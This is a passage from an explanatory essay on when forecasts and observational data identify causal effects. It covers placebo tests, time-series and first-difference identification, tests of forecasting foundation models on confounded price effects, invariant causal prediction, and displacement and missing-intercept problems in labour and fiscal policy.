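Imbens and Xu checked the new methods' apparent success on the CPS data with a placebo test, which estimates the programme's "effect" on something it could not have changed. The outcome was earnings in 1975, before the training, and they adjusted for the remaining characteristics, including 1974 earnings. The estimates were close to zero with the randomised control group, but with the survey men every method gave a large, statistically significant negative estimate, even after trimming. The trainees evidently differed from the survey men in ways that the remaining characteristics did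 not capture. Adding 1975 earnings might remove that difference, but the data cannot confirm that it does.

Other results suggest that the CPS estimates were accurate partly by luck. In the full sample they were about right on average but wrong about individuals. Estimated effects for different kinds of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experimental estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817. The subset with known 1974 earnings contains only 62% of LaLonde's male trainees, and the experimental effect in it is twice as large as in the full male sample. When Imbens and Xu applied the modern methods to all of LaLonde's men, most estimates were negative. For women, the methods often came close to the experimental result, but the standard errors were large and the data on women failed a placebo test based on the number of children in 1975.

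Individual records can support a causal conclusion when something is known about how people got the treatment. Imbens and Xu show this with a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which earlier researchers had used to study how winning money affects work. Winners were drawn at random, though some people had bought more tickets than others and some didn't answer the survey. The records included six years of earnings before the win, and the data readily passed the placebo tests. In LaLonde's data, the randomised control group of 425 men gave a usable estimate without any adjustment. When researchers used nearly 16,000 men from surveys instead, they tried many more methods but could not establish which estimate to believe.

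### When predictions from time series are causal

An economist with only monthly totals cannot compare trained and untrained people in the same month, but can compare what happens after different decisions by the ministry, allowing for the circumstances in which it made them. *When are time series predictions causal?* (Carlson and Shephard, 2026) sets out when the difference between two forecasts equals a causal effect.

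Let x_t be the number of training places in month t, and y_{t+h}(x) the unemployment rate h months later if the ministry had set x_t to x. Let I_t be everything the economist conditions on, which includes the full history of places and unemployment and any other relevant variables observed before the decision. If x_t is independent of the potential outcomes given I_t, then

E[y_{t+h}(x) − y_{t+h}(x′) | I_t] = E[y_{t+h} | I_t, x_t = x] − E[y_{t+h} | I_t, x_t = x′].

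The left side is the average causal effect of choosing x instead of x′, and the right side is the difference between two conditional expectations that a forecaster can estimate. The condition is unconfoundedness applied to a sequence of decisions. It holds if, given I_t, the remaining reasons for the ministry's choice are unrelated to the remaining causes of unemployment. An administrative delay might be unrelated to those causes, but a confidential forecast of a slump would not be.

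The effect in this formula includes any later decisions that the first one brings about. Suppose

y_t = 0.8y_{t−1} − 0.2x_t + w_t

x_t = 1.5y_{t−1} + v_t,

with places in hundreds and independent shocks w_t and v_t. A hundred extra places lower unemployment by 0.2 points this month. If next month's places stayed the same, unemployment next month would be 0.16 points lower. But the ministry sees the improvement and funds 30 fewer places, so unemployment ends up only 0.10 points lower. The difference between the two forecasts is 0.10. An economist who wants the effect with later places held fixed has to ask a different question.

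Carlson and Shephard also assume that the ministry's decision cannot affect unemployment before it happens. If jobseekers hear in April about June's courses and stop looking for work, the economist should treat the April announcement as the decision. The equations for how the rest of the economy responds must also stay the same when x_t changes. This assumption sets aside the Lucas critique, and it is easier to accept for one unusual month than for a new funding rule.

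Meeting these conditions makes the effect identifiable, but a single economy has only one history, so an economist has to estimate the effect by averaging over many months and assuming the relation was stable across them. A researcher with individual records can average over many people in the same month.

### When changes in treatment identify effects

Some data combine both features, such as yearly figures on training places and unemployment in many regions. Poor regions may always have more places and more unemployment, so comparing levels is misleading. Economists often try to avoid this by using changes in the number of places instead. Huber (2026), in *When Do Treatment Changes Identify Causal Effects?*, shows that identifying a causal effect from such changes takes more than removing the lasting differences between regions.

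Suppose a region's places in years 0 and 1 are

D₀ = U + W₀ and D₁ = U + W₁,

where U is the region's lasting disadvantage and W₀ and W₁ are the parts of funding that vary over time. Unemployment in either year is

Y_t = −0.2D_t + U + V_t,

so the true effect of training is −0.2. All the separate components are independent, with a variance of 1. The table compares four ways of estimating the effect. In the middle column, W₁ has nothing to do with W₀. In the last column, W follows a random walk, so W₁ is W₀ plus a new shock.

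| Method | Unrelated from year to year | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Regress Y₁ on D₁ | +0.30 | +0.13 |
| Regress Y₁ on the change D₁ − D₀ | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Use the change as an instrument for D₁ | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Regress the change in Y on the change in D | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Regressing unemployment on the change in places gives only half the true effect when funding is unrelated from year to year, even though the change doesn't contain U. Regions that gain places in year 1 are often those that had unusually few in year 0, so a region that gains 100 places has, on average, only 50 more in year 1 than other regions. When funding follows a random walk, the change is unrelated to the starting level and the regression gives the right answer, even if the effect differs between regions or past training has lasting effects.

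Without the random walk, using the change as an instrument corrects the estimate by dividing it by that factor of one half. But this requires past training to have no direct effect on current unemployment, a strong assumption for a programme meant to teach lasting skills. The effect must also be the same for every region with the same observed characteristics. Otherwise the estimate is a weighted average of different effects, and some weights can be negative.

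Huber proves that regressing changes on changes recovers a constant effect if the lasting confounder cancels out of either the change in treatment or the change in the outcome, so the researcher can be wrong about one of them. For example, if disadvantage U influenced unemployment half as much in year 0 as in year 1, it would remain in the change in unemployment, but the estimate would still be −0.2.

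All the methods based on changes require the change in places to be unrelated to new shocks to unemployment. These methods all fail if the ministry adds places in a region where a factory has just closed.

If the random-walk model holds, estimates based on levels with suitable controls should agree with estimates based on changes, so comparing them tests the model. Huber made this comparison for cigarette demand in 46 US states between 1963 and 1992, and found that the price effect estimated from changes in price differed substantially from the estimates from the other methods. The difference alone does not show which estimate is wrong. If the effect of price varies with the price level, each method may be averaging the effect over different parts of the price range.

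## Does an accurate forecast show that the estimated effect is right?

Huber could not tell which estimate of the cigarette price effect was wrong, because nobody knows the true effect. Forecasts are easier to check, since the forecaster only has to wait for the outcome. Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether models that forecast accurately also estimate effects correctly, by scoring the same models on both tasks. They relied mainly on simulated data, where the researcher knows the true effect. In both, the models that forecast accurately often got the effect wrong.

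### A simulated market with and without confounding

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, studied how sales respond to prices. A retailer may offer deeper discounts when it expects strong demand, for reasons that its sales records leave out. Let p be the logarithm of a product's price, q the logarithm of its sales and ξ the unrecorded part of demand. A simple version of the problem is

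q = βp + ξ + ε

p = z − δξ,

where δ is how strongly prices respond to demand, and z contains everything else that moves the price, such as costs. A regression of q on p has the slope

β − δ · Var(ξ)/Var(p).

Suppose a 1% price increase lowers sales by 2%, so β is −2. If δ is 0.5, and ξ and z are independent with variances of 1, the slope is −2 − 0.5/1.25 = −2.4. This slope forecasts well while the retailer keeps pricing the same way, but it overstates how much sales would fall if the retailer raised the price.

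Hong and colleagues simulated weekly sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores over three years, with prices and promotions modelled on real store records. They made two versions of each dataset from the same random draws, and discounts deepen when unrecorded demand is high in only one of them. They trained the models on the first 140 weeks and used them to predict the last 16.

The forecast error is the total absolute error in predicted sales as a percentage of total sales. Hong and colleagues measured the effect error by raising or lowering the price of a product or brand by 10% in 32 scenarios and comparing the predicted proportional change in sales with the true one.

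Most of the models are foundation models, which are trained on many other datasets and can then make predictions from new data without further training. TabPFN, TabICLv2 and TabFM work with tables, Chronos-2 works with time series, and CCPFN is meant for estimating causal effects. LightGBM is a standard method based on decision trees. Double machine learning is an econometric method that here uses instruments, which are variables that affect the price but are unrelated to unrecorded demand. The table gives average errors in percent over five datasets.

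| Model | Forecast error, confounded | Effect error, confounded | Forecast error, unconfounded | Effect error, unconfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 33.5 | 9.2 | 34.8 | 6.6 |
| TabPFN | 35.3 | 9.4 | 36.6 | 5.2 |
| Chronos-2 | 35.8 | 8.3 | 35.9 | 9.7 |
| TabICLv2 | 40.9 | 7.7 | 40.5 | 5.4 |
| TabFM | 41.1 | 6.4 | 41.1 | 7.2 |
| CCPFN | 41.5 | 7.5 | 41.2 | 7.9 |
| Double machine learning, with instruments | 36.2 | 4.6 | 35.7 | 4.8 |
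| Predicting no effect | – | 14.4 | – | 16.8 |

The forecast errors are almost the same in the two versions, so an analyst who looked only at forecasts could not tell that prices were confounded. In the confounded market, the two best forecasters without instruments, LightGBM and TabPFN, also have the largest errors in the estimated effect. This may be partly because LightGBM learned from the whole panel, while TabFM and CCPFN can only handle small samples.

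Confounding increased errors in the estimated effect most for LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICLv2, whose errors were 1.4 to 1.8 times as large as in the unconfounded market. The other three foundation models were about equally inaccurate in both markets. CCPFN's causal training did not help, probably because the training assumes that the inputs include every factor that affects both price and sales.

Hong and colleagues also varied the amount of data, from 100 store-weeks (one store's records for one week) to more than 100,000 for LightGBM. In the confounded market, more data generally improved the forecasts, but the errors in the effects estimated by models without instruments stayed flat or grew. In the unconfounded market, both forecast and effect errors generally fell. In the two-equation example, more data from the same pricing policy would only make the estimate of −2.4 more precise.

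### How an instrument can improve the forecast and worsen the effect

The simulated data include two instruments: the product's cost to the chain when it last set the regular price, and a random number that determines how deep each promotion is. Hong and colleagues gave the models the instruments as additional inputs instead of applying the usual instrumental-variables formula. The inputs took two forms, the raw values and the residuals from a regression of price on the instruments and controls. The residuals are the part of the price that those variables don't explain.

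| Model (confounded market) | Forecast error: no instruments | Residuals | Raw instruments | Effect error: no instruments | Residuals | Raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 33.5 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 15.3 |
| TabPFN | 35.3 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 19.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 40.9 | 38.1 | 35.4 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| TabFM | 41.1 | 36.5 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| CCPFN | 41.5 | 38.9 | 40.7 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
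| Chronos-2 | 35.8 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 |

With the raw instruments, every tabular model forecast better but predicted the effect of price worse. LightGBM, TabPFN and TabICLv2 predicted the effect less accurately than a constant prediction of zero would have.

The two-equation example shows why, if we treat z as the instrument. Someone who knows both p and z can work out unrecorded demand exactly, because ξ = (z − p)/0.5. The best forecast is then

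q = −2p + 2(z − p) = −4p + 2z.

If ε has a variance of 1, this lowers the variance of the forecast error from 1.8 to 1. But the coefficient on price is now −4, twice the true effect. At a given z, the price can be higher only if demand is weaker, so the coefficient on price also includes the whole effect of weak demand.

The residual is r = p − z = −0.5ξ, and the same forecast in terms of p and r is −2p − 2r. The two versions use the same information and give identical forecasts, but they hold different things fixed when the analyst changes the price. Holding r fixed also holds demand fixed, so the predicted effect is the true −2, whereas with z fixed a higher price implies weaker demand. Forecast accuracy therefore gives the analyst no reason to prefer the version with r, and in the experiment TabICLv2 even forecast better with the version with z.

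### Double machine learning

Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors set out double machine learning in 2018. It uses flexible prediction methods to deal with the controls, such as store, product and week, and a simple regression to estimate the effect:

1. Split the data in two. In one half, train models to predict sales, price and the instrument from the controls.
2. In the other half, subtract these predictions from the actual values. Then swap the halves and repeat, so that no model makes predictions for data it has already seen.
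3. Estimate the effect from what remains. With one instrument, the estimate is Σz̃q̃ / Σz̃p̃, where the tildes mark the remainders.

Removing the controls' influence from both sales and the instrument makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the first step. If each prediction misses a tenth of a control's influence, the bias is about a hundredth of what it would be if the analyst ignored that control. Without an instrument, the analyst uses p̃ in place of z̃. The method then corrects only for recorded confounders and would still give −2.4 in the example.

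In the confounded market, double machine learning estimated the effect with an error of 4.6%. Even someone who knew the true demand equation would have an error of 4.2%, because the recorded prices are rounded. The method's forecasts were slightly worse than those of the best models. The test favoured the method, since the instruments were valid by construction and the simulated sales equation closely matched the one the method assumes. In real markets, a retailer's costs may be related to demand, which would make them invalid as instruments.

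### A check on real sales

Real records don't show what sales would have been at another price, so Hong and colleagues tested only whether the models predicted lower sales after a 10% price increase. They used records for 60 kinds of cracker and 60 breakfast cereals from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. Of the models tested, only double machine learning used instruments.

| Model | Crackers: forecast error (%) | Crackers: right direction (%) | Cereals: forecast error (%) | Cereals: right direction (%) |
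|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 36.8 | 83.4 | 49.9 | 94.2 |
| TabPFN | 38.3 | 84.4 | 38.0 | 78.8 |
| LightGBM | 38.9 | 91.5 | 36.7 | 83.8 |
| TabICLv2 | 43.7 | 85.2 | 41.3 | 89.2 |
| Double machine learning | 46.3 | 100 | 44.2 | 100 |
| TabFM | 48.4 | 84.4 | 49.4 | 86.9 |

The best forecasters of cracker sales and of cereal sales each predicted the wrong direction in about one case in six. Double machine learning predicted the right direction every time, but this is less impressive than it looks. The method estimates one set of price effects for a whole category, so its score depends on getting the signs of a few coefficients right, not on thousands of separate predictions.

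Confounding in the simulated market made sales look too sensitive to price. That error would not lead a model to predict that a price increase raises sales, so the predictions in the wrong direction for Dominick's need a different explanation. Dominick's may sometimes have charged more when demand was strong. The models may also have attributed the effect of a discount to the promotion label, which stayed the same when the price changed. The test shows that accurate forecasts can come with implausible price effects, but not how much of the problem is due to confounding.

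### Forecasts under two future paths

Some newer time-series models can make conditional forecasts, such as a forecast of sales under a given price schedule. A planner can enter two schedules and interpret the difference between the forecasts as the effect of switching from one to the other. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether this interpretation is right for four such models. The main test used simulated series from the system

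Z_t = 0.6Z_{t−1} + noise

X_t = 0.5X_{t−1} + αZ_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = 0.5Y_{t−1} + X_t + γZ_{t−1} + noise.

The planner controls X, and Z is a confounder. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in the same period. In the randomised version of the system, α is zero, so Z does not affect X.

Bai gave each model a simulated history and asked for two forecasts, one with a higher path for X. The response is the difference between the two forecasts in the first period, divided by the change in X. The confounding gap is the average response after confounded histories minus the average response after randomised ones. A model that recovers the true effect has a response of 1 in both cases, so its gap is zero, while a model that relies on the association between X and Y has a larger response after confounded histories. Measuring the gap requires both kinds of history but not knowledge of the true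 effect.

A gap of zero is not enough to show that a model is right. Google's TimesFM-2.5 has a gap of zero when used without its add-on for other variables, because its forecasts then don't respond to X.

### The least-squares reference line

Bai compared the models with an ordinary regression of Y_t on Y_{t−1} and X_t, fitted to each history. If the confounder is hidden, the response of this regression in a long history is

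1 + γπ,

where π is the coefficient on X_t when we regress the omitted Z_{t−1} on X_t and Y_{t−1}. This is the formula for omitted-variable bias again. With α and γ both equal to 1, the response is about 1.51 after a confounded history and 0.88 after a randomised one, so the gap is 0.63. (The response is not exactly 1 in the randomised case because Y_{t−1} still carries information about Z.) Repeating the calculation for other values of α and γ gives the gap that least squares would have in each case, and plotting the models' gaps against these predictions shows whether they are more or less confounded than a regression.

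The second column of the next table shows how much a model's gap increases for each unit increase in the least-squares gap when the confounder is hidden. The third shows how much of the gap remains when the model also receives the confounder's future values, which are enough to remove the gap entirely. The last two give the response after randomised histories, where the true effect is 1.

| Model | Slope against the least-squares gap | Gap remaining when the confounder's future is known | Response, confounder hidden | Response, confounder's future known |
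|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with its regression add-on | 1.26 | 88% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0% | 0.92 | 1.00 |

TabPFN-TS was about as confounded as a regression, and the other three models were more confounded. Bai attributes the extra confounding to how those three models treat time. Their responses are close to those of a regression that omits Y_{t−1}, whose coefficient on X also includes the accumulated effects of earlier periods.

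Giving Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 only the confounder's past values barely changed their responses. Bai's reference line for this case assumes that a forecaster must infer the confounder's next values from X. This assumption favours the models, because Y in the first forecast period depends on the confounder's last value, which is already in the history. When TiRex-2 was also given the future values, it made a different error. Its forecasts responded too little to X, even after randomised histories.

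When Bai removed the effect of X on Y, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 still had average responses of 0.47 and 0.48 after confounded histories, but zero after randomised ones. Longer histories did not remove the gap. On a separate public benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases, the two models forecast the outcome more accurately than an unadjusted regression, but predicted the direction of an intervention's effect correctly in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for the regression.

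### Systems that look the same but have different effects

It would be unfair to blame a model for missing an effect that the data cannot identify. Bai therefore constructed pairs of systems in which X and Y have the same variances and covariance, but X has different effects on Y. In one such pair, Z has a variance of 1 and X equals Z plus noise with a variance of 1. The equations for Y are

System A: Y = X + Z + noise with a variance of 6.25

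System B: Y = 3Z + noise with a variance of 2.25.

In both systems, X has a variance of 2, Y has a variance of 11.25 and their covariance is 3. If all the variables are normally distributed, no amount of data on X and Y can distinguish the two systems, even though the effect of X is 1 in system A and zero in system B. Every method should then give the same answer for both, and the models nearly did.

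The effect is identifiable once the data include Z and its future values. A regression recovered 100% of the difference between the paired effects, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%, so the two models' errors were not due to a lack of information. Bai also found that a simple linear classifier could use Chronos-2's internal state to identify whether a history was confounded, with 96% accuracy. The model had encoded much of the relevant information but used little of it in its forecasts.

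### Training on simulated interventions

Bai then trained Chronos-2 further on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomised. This took less than ten minutes on a laptop. Before the experiment, Bai had defined success as cutting the gap by at least half while raising forecast errors by no more than 5%.

| Further training | Gap reduction, confounder's past known | Gap reduction, confounder's future known | Increase in forecast error, mean | Increase in forecast error, median |
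|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated interventions only | 78% | 82% | 47% | 10% |
| Adding series like those in the original training | 83% | 82% | 10% | 11% |
| Adding such series and adjusting the model less | 52% | 61% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The forecast errors are for 200 real hourly series. Much of their average increase came from the model losing what it had learned in its original training, and mixing in similar series prevented most of that. Only the last method in the table met Bai's criterion.

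That success is more modest than the reduction in the gap suggests. In one set of runs with the last method, the response after confounded histories fell from 1.72 to 1.46, while the response after randomised histories rose from 0.75 to 1.01. The true effect is 1, so half of the reduction came from correcting responses that had been too small. A regression gives about 1.42, so after confounded histories the model was still about as confounded as a regression. It also became worse at distinguishing the paired systems, recovering 61% of the difference instead of 75%.

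Bai also tested the models on two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose controls had been set at random. In the wind tunnel, the original models' responses were a fifth to a half of the true effect. After training on simulated interventions alone, Chronos-2's responses there rose to about two-thirds or three-quarters of the true effect, but in the light tunnel they were 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect. The experiment gives strong evidence that these models' answers depend on how the historical data they were given had been generated. It is much less clear how large the errors would be in a firm's data, because Bai chose the strength of the confounding.

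### Do causal predictors forecast better when conditions shift?

A model with accurate forecasts can have the wrong effects, but perhaps a model with the right effects will forecast better after conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give the theoretical basis for this idea. They consider data from several environments, such as regions, periods or policy regimes, and assume that in each environment e

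Y^e = m + X^e b + ε^e.

The coefficients b and the distribution of the error are the same in every environment, and the error is independent of the regressors with nonzero coefficients. The regressors can vary between environments in any way. The direct causes of Y satisfy this condition if there are no hidden confounders and nothing else that differs between environments acts directly on Y. Haavelmo called this property of an equation autonomy in 1944.

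Peters and colleagues look for causes by testing every possible set of regressors for invariance across environments and keeping only the variables that appear in every set that passes. Suppose a shop owner tries to explain sales by price, season and online reviews. If the only sets that pass are price with season, and all three together, the method returns price and season. With tests at the 5% level, the probability that the list contains only causes is at least 95%, though the list may miss some. If the environments don't differ, even the empty set passes and the method returns nothing.

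*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) extends the method to time series in which the researcher doesn't know when conditions changed. The extended method can detect effects within the same period, which a Granger test misses. Like a test for super exogeneity, it needs past changes that shifted the regressors without also directly affecting the outcome.

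Under the same assumptions, a model with all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the regressors can change by any amount. If they change only mildly, a non-causal regressor may still improve the forecast.

### The evidence from real data, and the replies

The causal sets were small in the 16 tasks where Nastl and Hardt found no advantage for causal predictors. The set for predicting diabetes, for example, had 4 of the 25 variables. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Five tasks included variables that were probably effects of the outcome, and in all five, adding these variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt also applied the search method of Peters and colleagues to six tasks, and it found causes in only one. They conclude that the theory is sound but its assumptions are unlikely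 to hold in this kind of data.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not test the theory, because many of the supposedly causal variables had unstable relations with the outcome, while many of the other variables had stable ones. In predicting income, for instance, the supposedly causal variables with unstable relations included race and place of birth.

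They also simulated a case in which the causal model predicts better. The outcome is y = ax + s·b′r + noise, where x is the causal variable, r contains the non-causal ones, and s changes from 1 in the training data to −1 in the test data. Suppose x and r are unrelated, the noise has a variance of 1, and b′r has a variance of v. With enough data, the model with every variable has an error variance of 1 in the training data and 1 + 4v in the test data, while the causal model has an error variance of 1 + v in both. This confirms that causal predictors can forecast better when the other relations reverse, but not that such reversals are common.

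An unstable relation doesn't prove that Nastl and Hardt misclassified a variable. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that the relation between an outcome and its observed causes, c, can change if other causes, u, are unobserved:

E[y | c] = Σ E[y | c, u] · P(u | c), summing over the values of u.

The second factor can vary even if the first is the same everywhere. In the labour agency's example, training places do affect unemployment, but the regression on places alone still failed when the ministry introduced the lottery.

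Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, likewise attribute the improvement from extra variables to the information they can carry about hidden confounders that change between environments. Adding still more variables may not improve accuracy further. In slides for a 2026 conference, Reddy and colleagues report that a neural network was 69.7% accurate in new environments with clearly causal variables, 73.8% with a wider set of possible causes, and 73.3% with all the variables.

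Whether causal knowledge helps also depends on the size of the shift and the amount of new data. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a forecaster with old data, n observations from the new environment, and k sets of regressors that might be invariant. They prove that the forecaster can reliably pick the best set if its squared error is lower than the others' by at least the order of log(k)/n, given enough old data and some limits on how the regressors shift. If this margin is much smaller, no method can do so reliably. Larger shifts generally produce larger margins, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift. The proofs cover only linear regression.

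Causal predictors should help most with shifts that alter the regressor itself, such as a deliberate change in pricing. Researchers at the online fashion retailer Zalando combined double machine learning with a neural network that forecasts demand. They report in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) that on real data this method was more accurate than ordinary forecasting methods when the pricing policy changed, and slightly less accurate when it stayed the same.

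## Using an individual-level effect in an economy-wide forecast

A retailer that has measured how its customers respond to prices can use the estimate directly to forecast its own sales. The labour agency would find it harder to forecast the region's unemployment rate after an expansion of training. A lottery for training places shows how much better trained applicants do than untrained ones, but the regional rate depends on what happens to both groups and to people who never applied.

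Suppose 200 people are looking for work and employers have 100 vacancies, so without any training half of them would find a job. The agency trains 100 people chosen by lottery. Sixty of them find work, which leaves 40 jobs for the other 100. The lottery was fair, and it gives an effect of 20 percentage points, yet the same number of people have jobs as before. Training raised the trainees' chances by 10 points and lowered everyone else's by 10, and the comparison between the groups adds the two changes together. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives the correction as a sum:

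effect on the treated = difference between the groups + effect on the untreated.

Here the difference is 20 − 10 = 10 points. To forecast the total, the agency also has to count the jobs that the untrained people lost, which makes the effect zero.

Economists call this displacement, one of several ways a programme can affect people outside it. *Are active labour market policies effective in activating and integrating low-skilled individuals?* (Escudero, 2014) describes others. If jobseekers become easier to match with jobs, vacancies cost less to fill and firms may open more of them. Competition from newly trained people can hold wages down, which also encourages hiring, but a generous programme may make people less afraid of unemployment and push wages up. The total effect can even be larger than the effect on participants. For example, someone who retrains for an occupation with a shortage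 of workers might otherwise have found a job in their old occupation, and that job is now open to somebody else.

### Measuring displacement in France

To measure displacement, a researcher needs untreated people whom the programme could not have affected. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, created such a group by randomising twice. They studied a French programme in which private agencies gave intensive job-search help to graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. They sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas and, within each group, randomly set the share of eligible people in each area who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who in each area got the offer.

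The table shows the results eight months later for the 11,806 people in the survey who had not reported having a job at the start. A stable job has a permanent contract or one of at least six months. About 37% of people in the areas without the programme had a stable job.

| Comparison | Difference in share with a stable job (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People with an offer and people without one, in the same areas | +2.5 | 1.2 |
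| People without an offer, in areas with and without the programme | −2.1 | 1.3 |
| People with an offer, and people in areas without the programme | +0.3 | 1.1 |

An ordinary experiment would have measured only the difference in the first row. Most of that difference arose because the programme worsened outcomes for people in its area who had no offer.

Only 43% of the people offered the programme joined it. Using the offer as an instrument, Crépon and colleagues estimate that participants were 5.7 points more likely to have a stable job than others in the same areas, but only 3.6 points more likely than they would have been with no programme at all. So for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a stable job because of the programme. But for every 1,000 participants there were also about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who did not take part, and their chance of having a stable job fell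 by 2.1 points, a loss of 48 jobs. On these figures, the programme destroyed slightly more stable jobs than it created, whereas a standard evaluation would have shown a gain of 57.

Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative total seriously, because zero is well within the margin of error. The evidence for displacement in the full sample is significant only at the 10% level. It is much stronger for people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008 in areas with high unemployment, and so were looking for work as the recession hit. In this group, those without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas without the programme, compared with 0.9 points elsewhere. It is harder to explain why displacement was clear among men (−4.3 points) but not among women (−1.0), or why it did not detectably increase with the share of people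 who got an offer. The experiment may have been too small to show such an increase. Eligible graduates were on average only 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share with an offer from 25% to 75% changed the situation of fewer than a tenth of the people competing for jobs.

A model of job search explains why help for some jobseekers should harm others more in weak markets. Let θ be the number of vacancies per unit of search effort. An unaided jobseeker finds work at the rate f(θ), which rises with θ, and a person with help finds it at the rate e·f(θ), where e is greater than 1. When more people search effectively, θ falls unless firms open enough new vacancies to keep up, and f(θ) then falls for everybody. In a slump, firms are reluctant to hire however good the applicants are, so most of the benefit of searching better comes from getting a job ahead of someone else. Comparing people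 within one area measures e but not the fall in f(θ), because both groups face the same θ.

The effect on participants had also disappeared by 12 months, so even the correct eight-month figure would have been wrong as a forecast for the following year.

### The missing intercept

Macroeconomists meet the same problem when they compare regions. Benjamin Moll's lecture slides, *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, set it out with one equation. Let x_it be government spending in region i in year t, y_it the region's output, and X_t and Y_t the averages of the two across all regions. Suppose

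y_it = α + βx_it + γX_t + ε_it.

The coefficient β is the effect of a region's own spending, and γ is the effect on each region of spending in the country as a whole. If the remaining influences ε_it average zero across regions, averaging the equation gives

Y_t = α + (β + γ)X_t.

A national forecast needs β + γ, but a comparison between regions cannot identify γ because X_t is the same for every region in any one year. Researchers usually give each year its own intercept, α_t = α + γX_t, to remove recessions and other shocks that hit the whole country. This intercept also absorbs the national effect of spending, which is why the problem is called the "missing intercept". The omitted effect is positive if people in one region spend their extra income on goods from the others. It is negative if a boom in one region draws workers away from the rest, or if the central bank responds to higher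 spending by raising interest rates everywhere.

Nakamura and Steinsson (2011), in *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union*, estimated β from US military purchases between 1966 and 2006. Writing Y_it for output per person and G_it for military purchases per person, their regression is

(Y_it − Y_i,t−2)/Y_i,t−2 = α_i + δ_t + β(G_it − G_i,t−2)/Y_i,t−2 + ε_it,

where α_i allows each state its own trend and δ_t is the intercept for the year. Politicians may steer contracts towards struggling states, so they used national military build-ups as an instrument. When national military spending rises by 1% of GDP, it rises by more than 3% of state output in places such as California and Connecticut, and by less than half of 1% in places such as Illinois. The instrument is valid if the United States does not start a build-up because the states with many military contracts are doing badly compared with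 the others.

They estimate β at roughly 1.5. If spending in one state rises by 1% of its output relative to other states, its output rises by about 1.5% relative to theirs. This is a relative multiplier, and Nakamura and Steinsson use a theoretical model to show how far it can be from the national one. In one version of the model the relative multiplier is 0.83 whatever the central bank does, because the Federal Reserve cannot raise interest rates in California alone. The national multiplier depends heavily on the central bank:

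| Central bank's response to higher spending | National multiplier |
|---|---|
| Raises interest rates as firmly as the Federal Reserve did in the 1980s and 1990s | 0.20 |
| Keeps the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) fixed | 1.00 |
| Keeps the nominal interest rate fixed, when the extra spending is fairly short-lived | 1.70 |

This version cannot produce a relative multiplier as high as 1.5. A version in which people spend more when they work more can, but its national multiplier is also low if the central bank responds firmly. The regional estimate is therefore useful evidence about how the economy works, but a forecaster who applied 1.5 to a national spending plan would be making an unstated assumption about monetary policy.

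### Ways to recover it

*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) proposes filling the gap with evidence from national time series. Its main application is the cheques that the US government sent to households in 2008. Studies comparing households that received the money at different times suggest that they spent about 50 cents of each dollar at once and another 20 cents in the next quarter. These comparisons miss any effect on prices, wages, interest rates and taxes that reached all households.

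Wolf's idea is that a dollar of demand has the same side effects whoever spends it. If so, the missing part is the response of household consumption to a rise in government purchases:

total effect on consumption = direct effect on recipients + effect of equivalent government purchases on consumption.

The purchases must follow the same path over time as the households' extra spending, lead to the same taxes later, and happen under similar economic conditions, including the same response from the central bank. Time-series studies tend to find that a dollar of government purchases raises output by about one dollar. The purchases themselves account for that dollar, so private spending must hardly have changed. Wolf concludes that the missing intercept for the 2008 cheques was close to zero, and that the household studies' estimates were roughly right for the national economy.

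The equivalence holds exactly only if households and the government buy the same goods, borrow at the same interest rate, and have the same effect on how much people want to work. None of these is quite true, so Wolf simulated economies that break the assumptions and applied the method to the simulated data. In a standard model, the largest error was just over 3% of the peak response. Larger departures from the assumptions produced larger errors, and almost all of them overstated the effect, so Wolf suggests treating the result as an upper limit. In practice, the weak point is the time-series evidence on government purchases, which depends on finding changes in spending that were not responses to the economy.

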